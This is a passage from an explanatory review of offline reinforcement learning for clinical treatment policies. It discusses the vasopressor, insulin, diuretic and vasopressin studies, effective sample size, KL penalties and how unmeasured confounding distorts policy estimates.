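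The missing constant alone could explain the sign change. Suppose nearly all patients had a MAP of about 55 mmHg, or 5.5 standard deviations, and clinicians treated 20% of them regardless of blood pressure. A rule that contained only MAP would need a coefficient of −1.39/5.5, or about −0.25, to produce that rate. A policy that treated half of the patients would have a coefficient of zero, and one that treated 80% would have a coefficient of about 0.25. The coefficient would go from negative to zero to positive only because the policies treated more people. In the single-decision analysis, the MAP coefficient follows the same progression from the clinicians' policy to the suggested policy to the unpenalised policy. The real rule has eight other coefficients that also affect the overall treatment rate, so this explanation is possible but not proven.

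It might also explain why the method selected MAP rather than another characteristic. All the patients entered with a pressure below 60, so their readings probably vary little relative to their average. Lactate and bilirubin tend to vary much more from patient to patient. MAP may therefore be the closest substitute for a constant term among the nine characteristics, and changing its coefficient would treat more people while adding little to the penalty. The gain does not require choosing patients well. If the drug raised everyone's MAP by 10 mmHg, treating an extra 24% of patients at random would raise the average by 2.4 mmHg.

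The analyst could test this explanation by adding a constant term to both policies and letting it change without a penalty. The MAP coefficient would then describe only how treatment varies with pressure. If the coefficient stayed negative, the sign change would have come from the form of the rule.

### Sepsis, bleeding and missing fluids

Weisenthal and colleagues give a clinical explanation for the sign change. The nine characteristics in the model do not separate patients with sepsis from those with haemorrhage, although clinicians usually know which problem they are treating. Sepsis widens the blood vessels, and a vasopressor counteracts that directly. A bleeding patient has too little blood in the vessels and mainly needs it replaced.

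An invented example shows how this could make the drug look less useful at low pressures. Suppose that among the patients with the lowest pressures, 100 have sepsis and 100 are bleeding, and that the drug would raise final MAP by 6 mmHg in both groups. Bleeding patients also receive transfusions, so their final MAP without the drug is 58 mmHg, compared with 50 mmHg for septic patients. Clinicians give the drug to 40 of the septic patients and 10 of the bleeding ones.

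The 50 treated patients then average 57.6 mmHg and the 150 untreated patients 54.8, so the drug appears to add only 2.8. If nearly all the patients with milder low pressure have sepsis, the drug appears to add the full 6 in that group. A policy learned from these records would favour treatment at higher pressures, although the drug works equally well in both groups. This error is unmeasured confounding by diagnosis. Its direction depends on bleeding being more common at the lowest pressures, and the analysis provides no evidence of that.

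Intravenous fluid, which doctors usually give for low blood pressure before or together with a vasopressor, is another candidate. *Understanding How Clinicians Personalize Fluid and Vasopressor Decisions in Early Sepsis Management* reports a survey of 550 clinicians about hypothetical patients, in which the volume of fluid already received had the largest association with the decision to start a vasopressor. Prasad and colleagues likewise found that patients who had received more fluid were more likely to get the drug. Fluid can also raise blood pressure, so leaving it out could distort the estimated effect of the drug.

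The model omits these factors, but the database has some information about them. MIMIC-III records fluid balance, so an analyst could add the volume given before each decision. Its diagnostic codes could help separate sepsis from haemorrhage, and its notes might show what clinicians suspected at the time. Hospitals generally assign the codes after a stay, so a code for haemorrhage does not prove that anyone knew about the bleeding in the first 15 minutes. The codes would still allow a rough check. The explanation would look much more convincing if the MAP coefficient became negative when the analyst fitted the policies only to patients with sepsis.

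### A reward that counts every mmHg equally

Weisenthal and colleagues' other explanation is that the reward is too simple, because it includes neither survival nor the harm that vasopressors can do. A clinician might withhold the drug at 58 mmHg because the patient will probably recover without it, but give it at 45 mmHg despite the same risks. If the analysis includes the rise in pressure but not the risks, both patients look like good candidates for treatment. This would explain why the unpenalised policy treats almost everyone.

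A rise from 60 to 70 mmHg also earns the same reward as a rise from 40 to 50. One patient might finish at 45 without the drug and 51 with it, and another at 60 without it and 68 with it. Treating the second patient earns more reward, because the pressure rises by 8 rather than 6. If the reward counted only the reduction in the shortfall below 65, treating the first patient would earn more, 6 rather than 5. The choice of reward could therefore produce a preference for treating patients with higher pressures, even in records with no confounding.

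The penalty keeps the suggested policy from following this reward all the way to treating everyone, but the reward still determines the direction of the change. A stronger penalty would only make the change smaller, and if the direction is wrong, it would be best to make no change at all. Weisenthal and colleagues propose including death and illness in the reward in future work.

### A change that reviewers can question

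Relative sparsity did make the proposed policy easier to examine. The unpenalised policy also had a reversed MAP coefficient, but a reviewer looking at nine altered coefficients could easily have missed it or assumed that the other changes compensated for it. With only one change, the obvious question is why a patient with higher blood pressure should be at least as likely to get a drug that raises it, and a clinician can ask this without understanding importance weights. An analyst could then test possible explanations on the existing database by adding a constant term, including recorded fluids and diagnoses, or basing the reward on the shortfall below 65.

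A short list of changes is not evidence that they would help patients. The change the method isolated here goes against ordinary clinical reasoning, its confidence interval is compatible with no change, and several plausible explanations for it would make it a mistake. Weisenthal and colleagues want the medical team to review any treatment such a policy suggests, and acknowledge that trials are needed. On the present evidence, a reviewer would have good grounds to reject the change and keep the clinicians' coefficient.

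Weisenthal suggests applying the methods to different datasets. One option is MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. It covers admissions from 2008 to 2019 and includes about 73,000 intensive care stays, according to *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data*. It might contain enough eligible patients to narrow the interval for the MAP coefficient. More patients would not correct a missing constant, a missing diagnosis or an incomplete reward, so the analyst would also need to change the model.

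## Patient records: other treatment rules kept near practice

The vasopressor analysis kept its policy near recorded care by penalising changes to the coefficients. Other researchers have restricted a policy to treatments that clinicians often use, or have left most decisions to clinicians. Their results become harder to trust as the policies move further from practice.

### Following clinicians' most common choices

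*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* builds a policy from clinicians' own decisions in three steps:

1. Fit a decision tree that predicts the treatment from a patient's condition and recent history. The tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort patients into groups that clinicians treated similarly.
2. In each group, keep the k treatments that clinicians chose most often.
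3. Rescale the probabilities of those treatments so that they add up to 1.

Suppose clinicians give treatment A to 50% of a group, B to 30% and C to 20%. With k = 1, the policy always gives A. With k = 2, it gives A to 62.5% and B to 37.5%, and with k = 3 it reproduces current practice. An outcome-guided version always gives whichever of the k most common treatments had the best average outcome in the group.

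Steps 2 and 3 keep the importance weights small. A kept treatment's weight is 1 divided by the share of patients who received any kept treatment, so it is 2 for k = 1 and 1.25 for k = 2. The weights can be larger in the outcome-guided version. If C had the best average outcome and k were 3, every patient who received C would have a weight of 5. Both versions can drop treatments that clinicians sometimes give, which a penalty on KL(old, new) would never allow.

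The researchers tried the method on two sets of records. The first covers 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis from an American registry, with eight treatment options and at least two years of follow-up. The reward is 10 minus the disease activity score at the next visit, so higher is better. Most patients stay on the same drug from one visit to the next, so the researchers fitted one tree to predict whether clinicians would change the drug and another to predict the new drug. A third tree predicted the first prescription. Together, the trees predicted clinicians' choices better than a neural network that used the full history. The researchers consider linear models, which include Weisenthal and colleagues' logistic rule, less suitable because they do not sort patients into groups.

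The second set covers 11,482 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis. Every four hours for up to a day, the policy chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward is 100 if the patient survives and −100 otherwise.

The table gives average estimates over 50 random splits of each set, with the range of the middle half of the estimates in brackets. The researchers used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights.

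| Policy | Arthritis: value | Arthritis: effective sample | Sepsis: value | Sepsis: effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 (0.4 to 0.8) | 406 | 74.1 (66.8 to 82.9) | 64 |
| Three most common | −0.5 (−0.6 to −0.2) | 639 | 75.1 (73.7 to 76.6) | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three | 3.2 (0.8 to 4.1) | 17 | 85.3 (68.5 to 95.5) | 7 |
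| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 (−4.6 to 0.4) | 7 | 83.0 (76.3 to 88.2) | 19 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.0 (−4.3 to 3.0) | 5 | 89.3 (70.9 to 98.9) | 2 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 (−4.8 to 5.1) | 1 | 97.9 (59.7 to 99.6) | 2 |

In arthritis, always giving the most common treatment lowers estimated disease activity by 1.8 points per visit, an estimate based on about half of the test patients. In sepsis, choosing among the three most common treatments raises estimated survival from 85.8% to 87.6%. Both gains are plausible, but the ranges understate the uncertainty because they cover only half of the estimates and all 50 splits use the same patients. The researchers did not test either policy on patients from another source.

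In the last row of the table, random doses of fluids and vasopressors have the highest estimated value in sepsis, equivalent to 99% survival. This estimate depends on about two patients, who evidently survived, which is a reason to be cautious about the other estimates in the table.

### Why distance leaves so few patients

A recorded patient provides evidence about a new policy only if the policy might have made the same choices. When the policy always gives the most common treatment, anyone who received something else even once has a weight of zero. Most of the sepsis patients had six decisions. If clinicians chose the most common treatment half the time at each decision, only about 36 of the 2,297 test patients (1 in 64) would match at all six. The actual effective sample size, 64, is of the same order of magnitude. Allowing three treatments instead of one raises it to 629, because far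 more patients received one of the three every time.

Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, show how a small effective sample can make an estimate unreliable. They learned a policy for setting ventilator pressure from intensive care records, and its preferred setting matched the clinicians' in only 17% of patient states. Of the 1,457 test patients, one had 46% of the total weight and another had 25%, which was enough to keep the effective sample size below 4. The policy's estimated value looked good, even when the researchers repeatedly resampled the test patients to measure its uncertainty. After they removed those two patients, the estimate became much less certain and its lower bound fell.

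Capping the weights does not solve the problem. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, the main policy chooses among a language model's proposals by estimated value. Capping changed 47% of the policy's per-step ratios, but the effective sample size was still only 1.9 out of 500. The capped weights also no longer correspond exactly to the policy being evaluated.

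A larger effective sample is better, so Volkers and colleagues tried maximising it directly during the search and compared this with a KL penalty. Direct maximisation produced large effective samples without bringing the policy any closer to the clinicians' own, and it generalised less well to new patients. The KL penalty made the evaluations more reliable, but none of the resulting policies consistently outperformed clinicians. The effective sample size is therefore more useful as a check on a finished policy than as a target for the search.

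### Leaving most decisions to clinicians

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) kept a much larger share of their test patients in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. Loop diuretics make the kidneys remove salt and water, which helps when fluid in the lungs causes breathlessness. The policy determines once a day whether to give one. Lee and colleagues learned it from 29,765 stays at a Michigan hospital between 2015 and 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays in 2019. All the patients needed extra oxygen on their first day. Lee and colleagues sorted them into 60 states using 243 features from their records, and based the reward on whether they survived.

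Three constraints keep the policy near practice. Batch-constrained Q-learning rules out choices that clinicians seldom made, and a pessimistic model steers the policy away from choices whose consequences are uncertain. The policy also defers to clinicians in any state where the choice makes little difference to the expected outcome. It defers in 36 of the 60 states and matches the majority of clinicians in 22. In the other two, the policy always gives the drug, which clinicians gave about a third of the time.

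Deferral was essential, because without it no candidate policy had an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data, even with the other two constraints in place. On days when the policy defers, the ratio of new to old probabilities is exactly 1, so those days leave a patient's weight unchanged. The final policy had an effective sample size of 3,168 out of 6,805.

Estimated mortality fell from 6.22% to 5.70%, a reduction of 0.52 percentage points (95% interval −0.03 to 1.05). Lee and colleagues call this significant based on a one-sided test, but the interval includes zero. The evidence is stronger for the 2,152 stays that passed through one of the two states where the policy's choice is the opposite of the majority's. Estimated mortality there fell from 3.80% to 2.22%, a reduction of 1.58 points (0.38 to 2.75), with an effective sample size of 550.

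These stays make up 32% of the test set, so a reduction of 1.58 points among them amounts to 0.50 points overall. Nearly all of the estimated benefit therefore comes from patients who passed through those two states. They were older than average and had signs of mild kidney impairment, which may be why clinicians hesitated. Lee and colleagues argue that the patients might still benefit, because high levels of the hormone BNP suggest that they were retaining fluid. But that argument clearly fits only one of the states, where BNP averaged 540. In the other it averaged 406, close to the average of 397 among all patients.

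The result also depends on how analysts divide the data. When Lee and colleagues kept the deferral step but used only one training split and one definition of the states, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.46%, above the clinicians' 6.22%. Three other evaluation methods showed similar improvements for the final policy, but Lee and colleagues tested it only on records from the same hospital.

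### Starting vasopressin earlier

The best-known recent study was validated much more broadly but hardly constrains its rule to stay near practice. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, or OVISS (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), examined when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine. The rule was trained on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. Each hour, it recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting.

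The learning method, fitted Q-iteration, repeatedly estimates the future reward of each choice and prefers the choice with the higher estimate. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal by intensive care clinicians, the method did not penalize actions that clinicians never took in a given situation. The only limit on the rule was that it had to choose between starting and waiting, and it moved far from practice in the outside data.

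| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (μg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began (hours) | 5 | 4 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The medians of 0.20 and 0.37 describe different groups of patients, so the gap between them does not reflect timing alone. The rule also treats many less severely ill patients who never received vasopressin, which probably lowers its median dose. It would have started the drug in 8,884 patients, while clinicians started it in 3,186, so at least 5,698 of the recommended starts never happened. Both the rule and the clinicians started vasopressin in 2,362 patients, but in the same hour for only 338 of them (14%). The clinicians' timing therefore matched the rule's exactly for at most about 4% of the patients whom the rule would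 treat.

Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to estimate that the rule's average reward was 31 points higher than that of clinicians' care (95% interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the estimated difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). The article does not report an effective sample size for either estimate.

The second analysis compared hours in which the clinicians' action matched the rule with hours in which it did not. After adjustment for recorded differences, a match was associated with lower odds of death in hospital, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). This association is not an estimate of what mortality would be if every clinician followed the rule, and it cannot be converted directly into a number of lives saved.

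The association depended on the set-up. When the researchers put somewhat less weight on later rewards, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The association was not significant when they used two-hour periods or gave each component of the reward equal weight. Adjusting for hospital and unit characteristics in one database gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01).

Other researchers have criticised the reward, which gives one point for each hour survived, subtracts 20 for death and adds bonuses for improvements such as lower lactate. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that small bonuses can accumulate until they outweigh the penalty for death. They also consider the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison too weak. One rule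 delays vasopressin until norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 μg/kg/min, although guidelines suggest considering it at 0.25 to 0.5.

The apparent benefit is also larger than trials would suggest. Murray and colleagues cite pooled trials of vasopressin and related drugs in which the relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. In *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime (2026) describe a trial that started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.16, below the rule's 0.20, and found no significant difference in mortality. They still consider an early start promising because it may reduce the need for norepinephrine, but call it investigational. The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah pointed out in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital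 mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. A randomised trial described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* tests the timing directly by comparing starts at norepinephrine doses of 0.1 and 0.4.

### Insulin doses that seldom match

Conservative Q-learning is stricter in principle than the OVISS method because it lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data, but it can still produce a policy that seldom matches clinicians' choices. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) used it in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* to choose hourly insulin doses for the first day after an operation. Their model, GLUCOSE, also estimates the whole range of possible outcomes instead of only the average, so that rare but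 dangerous drops in blood sugar carry more weight. They trained it on 5,228 patients from one Boston hospital and tested it on 920 others from that hospital and 649 from a database of many American hospitals. Clinicians' doses were identical to the model's 27.3% of the time in the Boston test group and 20.3% of the time in the other.

With 24 hourly decisions and so few matches, importance weighting would rely on very little data. Desman and colleagues instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates from the records how much future reward tends to follow each dose in each condition, then applies those estimates to the doses the policy would choose. This method can evaluate a policy that no clinician followed for a whole day. But where clinicians never gave the recommended dose in similar conditions, the estimate depends on the fitted model's extrapolation. Distance from clinical practice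 is therefore still a problem, and there is no longer an effective sample size to show it.

The table gives average returns with 95% intervals.

| Test patients | Clinicians | GLUCOSE |
|---|---|---|
| Boston hospital | −1.29 (−1.37 to −1.20) | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.06) |
| Other hospitals | −1.02 (−1.16 to −0.89) | −0.63 (−0.74 to −0.52) |

The advantage shrinks from 1.29 to 0.39 at the other hospitals. One probable reason is that Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and chose the one that did best on the Boston test patients, so those patients no longer provided an independent test. In the ventilation study, Volkers and colleagues found that the best of 40 models appeared to beat clinicians even though 47.5% of the models did not. The test at the other hospitals is fairer, but it covers a selected group because Desman and colleagues had to exclude 4,838 patients whose medication doses were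 unclear.

The reward also favours the model's own target. Desman and colleagues define good control as a glucose level between 70 and 180 mg/dL, but the reward is highest from 140 to 180 and negative below about 128. A clinician who keeps a patient at 120 is therefore penalised for good control. The largest disagreements were around 140, where Boston clinicians gave an average of 5.9 units of insulin and the model recommended 1.8. The lower dose may well be safer, but part of the model's estimated advantage could come from scoring clinicians against a target they were not pursuing.

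As a check that does not depend on this reward, two endocrinologists reviewed the complete records of 20 patients and proposed their own hourly doses. In Boston, GLUCOSE's doses differed from theirs by an average of 0.90 units, compared with 1.97 for the treating clinicians' doses. At the other hospitals, the average differences were 1.90 and 2.24. This is encouraging evidence that GLUCOSE's doses are sensible, but the comparison measures agreement with two experts rather than patients' outcomes.

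A KL penalty with a tiny weight does not guarantee closeness either. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* reports that a fluid and vasopressor policy with a penalty weight of 0.0005 had higher estimated returns than clinicians. Under KL(new, old), a treatment advantage of 0.01 on the reward scale would be 20 times that weight, enough to multiply the odds of treatment by almost 500 million. Because closeness to practice depends on the size of the rewards, readers also need to see the treatment probabilities or the effective sample size.

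### When agreement goes with better outcomes

In both the OVISS and GLUCOSE studies, patients did better when clinicians' decisions matched the policy. Patients whose insulin doses were closest to GLUCOSE's recommendations spent the most time in the target range. Desman and colleagues suggest that following the model more closely could therefore improve glucose control, but the same pattern can appear even when the choice of dose has no effect.

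Suppose 60 of 100 patients have stable glucose and stay in range 95% of the time, while the other 40 are unstable and stay in range 70% of the time, and the dose affects neither figure. Stable patients need little insulin, so the model's dose matches the clinician's for half of them, but it matches for only a tenth of the unstable patients. The 34 patients with matching doses then spend 92% of the time in range, compared with 81% for the other 66. This 11-point gap arises only because doses match more often for stable patients.

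Adjusting for stability would remove the gap if the records measured stability well. OVISS adjusts for recorded severity, but clinicians also know things that the records leave out. Murray and colleagues list antibiotics, culture results and control of the infection's source among the missing factors. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that an early start might reflect closer monitoring, which could improve survival even if vasopressin did not help. Decisions to limit care could have a similar effect. If doctors and a family agree not to escalate treatment for a dying patient, the patient does not get vasopressin, and the death is counted among cases where treatment disagreed with the rule.

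Kalimouttou and colleagues ran two checks for such problems. In the first, they replaced death with an outcome that the rule should not affect, whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour, and found no clear association. This check could expose some errors in the analysis but not confounding by severity, because how sick patients are does not affect whether they die in an odd or an even hour. In the second, more informative check, they replaced the learned rule with one that always starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins. Agreement with that rule was not associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). Early treatment alone therefore does not seem to explain the result, though hidden differences between patients still could.

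Testing a policy at more hospitals helps show whether a pattern is widespread, but not what causes it. If doctors everywhere withhold a drug from dying patients, the same bias will appear in every database. Likewise, a larger effective sample reduces the influence of chance but doesn't add the information needed to identify the cause.

Retrospective value estimates also assume that clinicians carry out every recommendation. Lee and colleagues expect their diuretic policy to work as an alert, and designed it to defer partly because doctors learn to ignore systems that interrupt them too often. Their estimated reduction in mortality does not account for ignored alerts, or for doctors who follow the advice only for patients they think it suits.

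## How unrecorded factors distort a policy change

Unmeasured confounding can make a new policy look better than current care when it is worse. Suppose 100 patients have identical recorded characteristics and would each score 60 on some outcome without treatment. Half of them have a trait that clinicians recognise but do not record. Treatment raises the score by 10 for patients with the trait and lowers it by 10 for the rest. The clinicians treat only the patients with the trait.

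In the records, treated patients average 70 and untreated patients 60, so treatment appears to add 10. A search without a penalty therefore selects a policy of treating everyone, with an estimated value of 70. If everyone were treated, the patients with the trait would actually finish at 70 and the others at 50, an average of 60, which is no better than treating nobody. The clinicians achieved 65, so the new policy appears to gain 5 points over current care but actually loses 5.

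The usual checks would not reveal the error. Half the patients received the treatment, so positivity seems to hold, no importance weight exceeds 2, the effective sample size is a reasonable 50, and the calibration curve is perfect.

### Copying the probabilities without the reasons

The fitted behavioural policy treats each of these patients with probability 0.5. If a hospital followed it by drawing treatments at random, half of the patients with the trait would miss a treatment that helps them, and half of the others would get one that harms them. The average would be 60. Half the patients would get a different treatment from the one their clinicians chose, even though the KL divergence from the fitted policy would be zero and the share treated would not change.

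| Policy | Share treated | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual care | 50% | 65 | 65 |
| Random draws from the fitted policy | 50% | 65 | 60 |
| KL-penalised policy, γ = 10 | 73% | 67.3 | 60 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 70 | 60 |

The importance-weighted estimate does not include the loss. When the suggested and behavioural policies agree, every weight is 1 and the estimated value is the observed average. That average benefited from the clinicians' knowledge of the trait, which the random draws do not use. Clinicians who review the suggested treatments might still act on what they know, but the estimated value does not describe that arrangement either.

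Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, study a setting where current decisions depend on both recorded and unrecorded factors, but the proposed policy can use only the recorded ones. Some methods for safe improvement do not account for this difference. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, point out that certain published guarantees compare a new policy only with baselines that use recorded characteristics. When there is unmeasured confounding, these guarantees do not cover a comparison with actual care, because actual care also depends on unrecorded factors.

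A perfect randomised trial would correct the estimated effect but would not recover the unrecorded information. In the example, the trial would find an average effect of zero, and every rule based on the recorded characteristics would still score 60. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) makes the general point that clinicians can outperform the best rule from a flawless trial if they have relevant information that the trial did not record, such as a patient's appearance, frailty, preferences or early signs of toxicity.

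Stensrud and colleagues show that, if there is no unmeasured confounding, the best rule based on recorded characteristics is at least as good as actual care. An analyst who relies on this assumption therefore cannot use the resulting estimate to answer a doctor who claims to know something useful that the records lack, because the assumption already rules out that claim.

### What a small KL divergence does limit

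Staying close still limits one kind of error. For patients with given recorded characteristics, let q be the behavioural policy's probability of treatment and p the suggested policy's. The suggested policy's gain over random draws from the behavioural policy is

average of (p − q) × effect,

where the effect is the average for patients with those characteristics. The estimated gain has the same form, with the estimated effect in place of the true one. If every estimated effect is wrong by at most B, the error in the gain is at most B times the average size of p − q.

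Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, links this to KL divergence. It implies that p and q differ by at most √(KL/2), whichever policy comes first in the divergence. The average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the bound carries over to the average divergence across patients:

error in the estimated gain ≤ B × √(KL/2).

In the example, a policy that treats 60% of patients has a divergence of about 0.02. With B = 10, the error is at most about 10 × √0.01 = 1. The policy's estimated gain over random draws is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and its true gain is 0, so the error is about equal to the bound.

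The bound alone does not establish whether the change helps. If the estimated gain is 1 and the error can be as large as 1, the true gain could be anywhere from 0 to 2. If the estimated effect were 4 instead of 10, the same shift in treatment would have an estimated gain of 0.4, and the true gain could be anywhere from −0.6 to 1.4. A stronger penalty would not resolve this, because halving the shift halves both the estimated gain and the possible error. When the estimated effect is the same for everyone, the sign of the true gain is certain only if that estimate is larger than B.

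Choosing B also requires judgement, because the records don't show how wrong the estimated effects are. In the earlier invented example of sepsis and haemorrhage, the drug appeared to add 2.8 mmHg at low pressures when it actually added 6, so B would have to be at least 3.2. The bound covers only a single decision, so it does not account for small changes that accumulate over a series of decisions.

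The larger problem in the example lies outside the bound altogether. The policy that treats 60% has an estimated value of 66 and a true value of 60, an error of 6. Only 1 point of this comes from the wrong effect. The other 5 are the loss of the clinicians' private information, which equals

average of (clinician's decision − q) × (the patient's own effect),

where the decision is 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. For patients with the trait this is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and for the others it is −0.5 × −10 = 5. Neither p nor the KL divergence appears in the formula, so no choice of γ reduces the loss. The quantity can also be negative. If the clinicians had treated exactly the wrong half, random draws would have improved on their care by 5 points.

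### Looking for the hidden factor behind one coefficient

Relative sparsity cannot remove confounding, but it can make some confounders easier to find. If only the coefficient for MAP has changed, reviewers can look for an unrecorded factor that varies with MAP, influences who gets the drug and affects the outcome. A clinician can probably name a few candidates quickly.

Weisenthal and colleagues mention two warning signs that a confounder is missing: a behavioural coefficient that surprises clinicians, and a clinician who reports relying on a factor the analyst did not collect. In either case, the analyst can then collect the missing factor if possible. For the vasopressor problem, they suggest microbiology results, which might identify sepsis more reliably than diagnostic codes.

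However, confounding may also affect a coefficient that has not changed. Suppose a vasopressor raises final MAP by 6 mmHg in patients with high lactate and does nothing for the rest. Among the patients with high lactate, clinicians treat those who look sickest. Without the drug, these patients would have finished 6 mmHg lower than the others. Treated and untreated patients therefore finish at the same pressure, and the drug appears to have no effect. Because changing the lactate coefficient offers no apparent benefit, the search leaves it unchanged, and lactate never appears on the list for review, even though it is the characteristic that should guide treatment.

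Correlation can also move the distortion to a different coefficient. Suppose MAP and heart rate have a correlation of 0.8, and an unrecorded factor linked to heart rate biases the estimated effects. The table gives the resulting slopes of the estimated value. A coefficient changes only if its slope exceeds λ.

| Source of the slope | MAP coefficient | Heart rate coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences in benefit, linked to MAP | 4.0 | 3.2 |
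| Unrecorded factor, linked to heart rate | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Total | 6.4 | 6.2 |

At λ = 6.3, a search that starts from the behavioural policy changes only the MAP coefficient. The search would have changed nothing without the unrecorded factor. Reviewers would look for a hidden factor related to blood pressure, but the one responsible is related to heart rate, so they should also ask about characteristics strongly correlated with the one that changed.

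### Leaving most decisions with clinicians

A hospital can still use much of what clinicians know but don't record if it changes only some of their decisions. In *Intervention effects based on potential benefit*, Levis, Ben-Michael and Kennedy (2024) study rules that select a limited share of patients, assign them the treatment that looks best, and leave the rest to their clinicians.

In the example of 100 patients, suppose the rule selects 20 at random and treats them all. About ten of them would have been treated anyway, so the rule changes treatment only for the other ten, who each lose 10 points. The average falls from 65 to 64. The rule treats 60% of patients, the same share as the policy that treats each patient with probability 0.6.

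| How the hospital treats 60% | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws for everyone | 66 | 60 |
| Clinicians decide, except for 20 patients | 66 | 64 |

Both policies have the same KL divergence from the fitted behavioural policy and the same estimated value, but one does far less harm. The KL penalty cannot distinguish them because it compares probabilities, not the decisions that individual patients receive. Deferring to clinicians, as the diuretic policy of Lee and colleagues often did, has the same advantage as the less harmful policy.

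Levis and colleagues bound the error for rules of this kind. Suppose that, among similar patients, the average outcome under a given treatment differs by at most some amount between those who received it and those who did not. The error in the rule's estimated value is then at most that amount times the share of patients whose treatment the rule changes. In the example, patients who got the treatment average 70 with it, and the others would average 50, so the amount is 20. The rule changes treatment for 10% of patients, so the error is at most 2, which equals the gap between 66 and 64. Unlike the bound based on KL divergence, this one accounts for private information, because patients the rule does not select keep their clinicians' actual decisions.

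To select patients, Levis and colleagues rank them by potential benefit, which is the size of the treatment effect multiplied by the probability that clinicians choose the worse option. A treatment that adds 10 points but already reaches 90% of a group has a potential benefit of 1. One that adds 4 points and reaches only 20% has a potential benefit of 3.2 and gets priority. Confounding can distort this ranking too. In the example of 100 patients, the potential benefit calculated from the records is 10 × 0.5 = 5, even though the clinicians made no mistakes.

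They applied the ranking to 13,011 deteriorating ward patients in the United Kingdom whom hospital staff had referred to critical care. Estimated survival at 28 days was 76% under current decisions about intensive care and 84% (95% interval 83 to 85) if every patient got the option that looked best. It was 80% under a rule that used only easily available facts, such as age, sex and sepsis. These estimates assume no unmeasured confounding, and the narrow intervals do not include the error that such confounding would cause.

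Comparing policies only where they disagree also reduces uncertainty. Guerdan and colleagues consider decisions such as whether to test a patient for a disease, where the records show disease status only for tested patients. Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients, and a proposed rule would test 150 of the same patients and 50 others. If the analyst assumes nothing about the 800 untested patients and bounds each policy's accuracy separately, the range for the difference in accuracy is 160 percentage points wide. But 750 patients go untested under both policies, so their unknown status affects both accuracies equally and cancels out of the difference. Only the 50 newly tested patients add uncertainty, so the range shrinks to 10 points.

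### The clinician's choice as a clue

A clinician's intended treatment can reveal information about factors the records omit. In the example, knowing that a clinician wants to treat a patient is as good as knowing that the patient has the trait. Stensrud and colleagues therefore study rules that use both the intended treatment and the recorded characteristics.

An analyst cannot simply add the clinician's decision to the vasopressor model as a tenth characteristic. In ordinary records the intended and actual treatments are the same, so no patient shows what happens when a clinician's intention is overruled. The missing averages have to come from elsewhere, for instance a randomised trial in the same population. If the trial shows what would happen on average if everyone got the treatment, then

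average under treatment for untreated patients = (average if everyone were treated − share treated × average among the treated) / share untreated.

In the example, this is (60 − 0.5 × 70)/0.5 = 50. The same calculation gives the outcome treated patients would have had without treatment.

| Clinician's intention | Average if treated | Average if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 70 | 60 |
| Do not treat | 50 | 60 |

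The best rule is to follow the clinician in both cases, for an average of 65. Comparing current care with treating everyone and with treating nobody gives the same answer more quickly. Treating everyone changes care only for the patients whom clinicians would leave untreated. If current care has the higher average, as it does here (65 against 60), clinicians are right on average to withhold treatment from those patients. The comparison with treating nobody tests their decisions to treat in the same way.

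For each kind of patient, the method gives one of three instructions: follow the ordinary rule, follow the clinician, or do the opposite of what the clinician intends. Stensrud and colleagues give a historical example where the third would have helped. In the 19th century, doctors sent women they expected to have complications to elite teaching wards, and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that these women were dying more often of childbed fever. They were the most likely to need surgery, which doctors often performed with unwashed hands after autopsies, so sending them elsewhere would have been safer.

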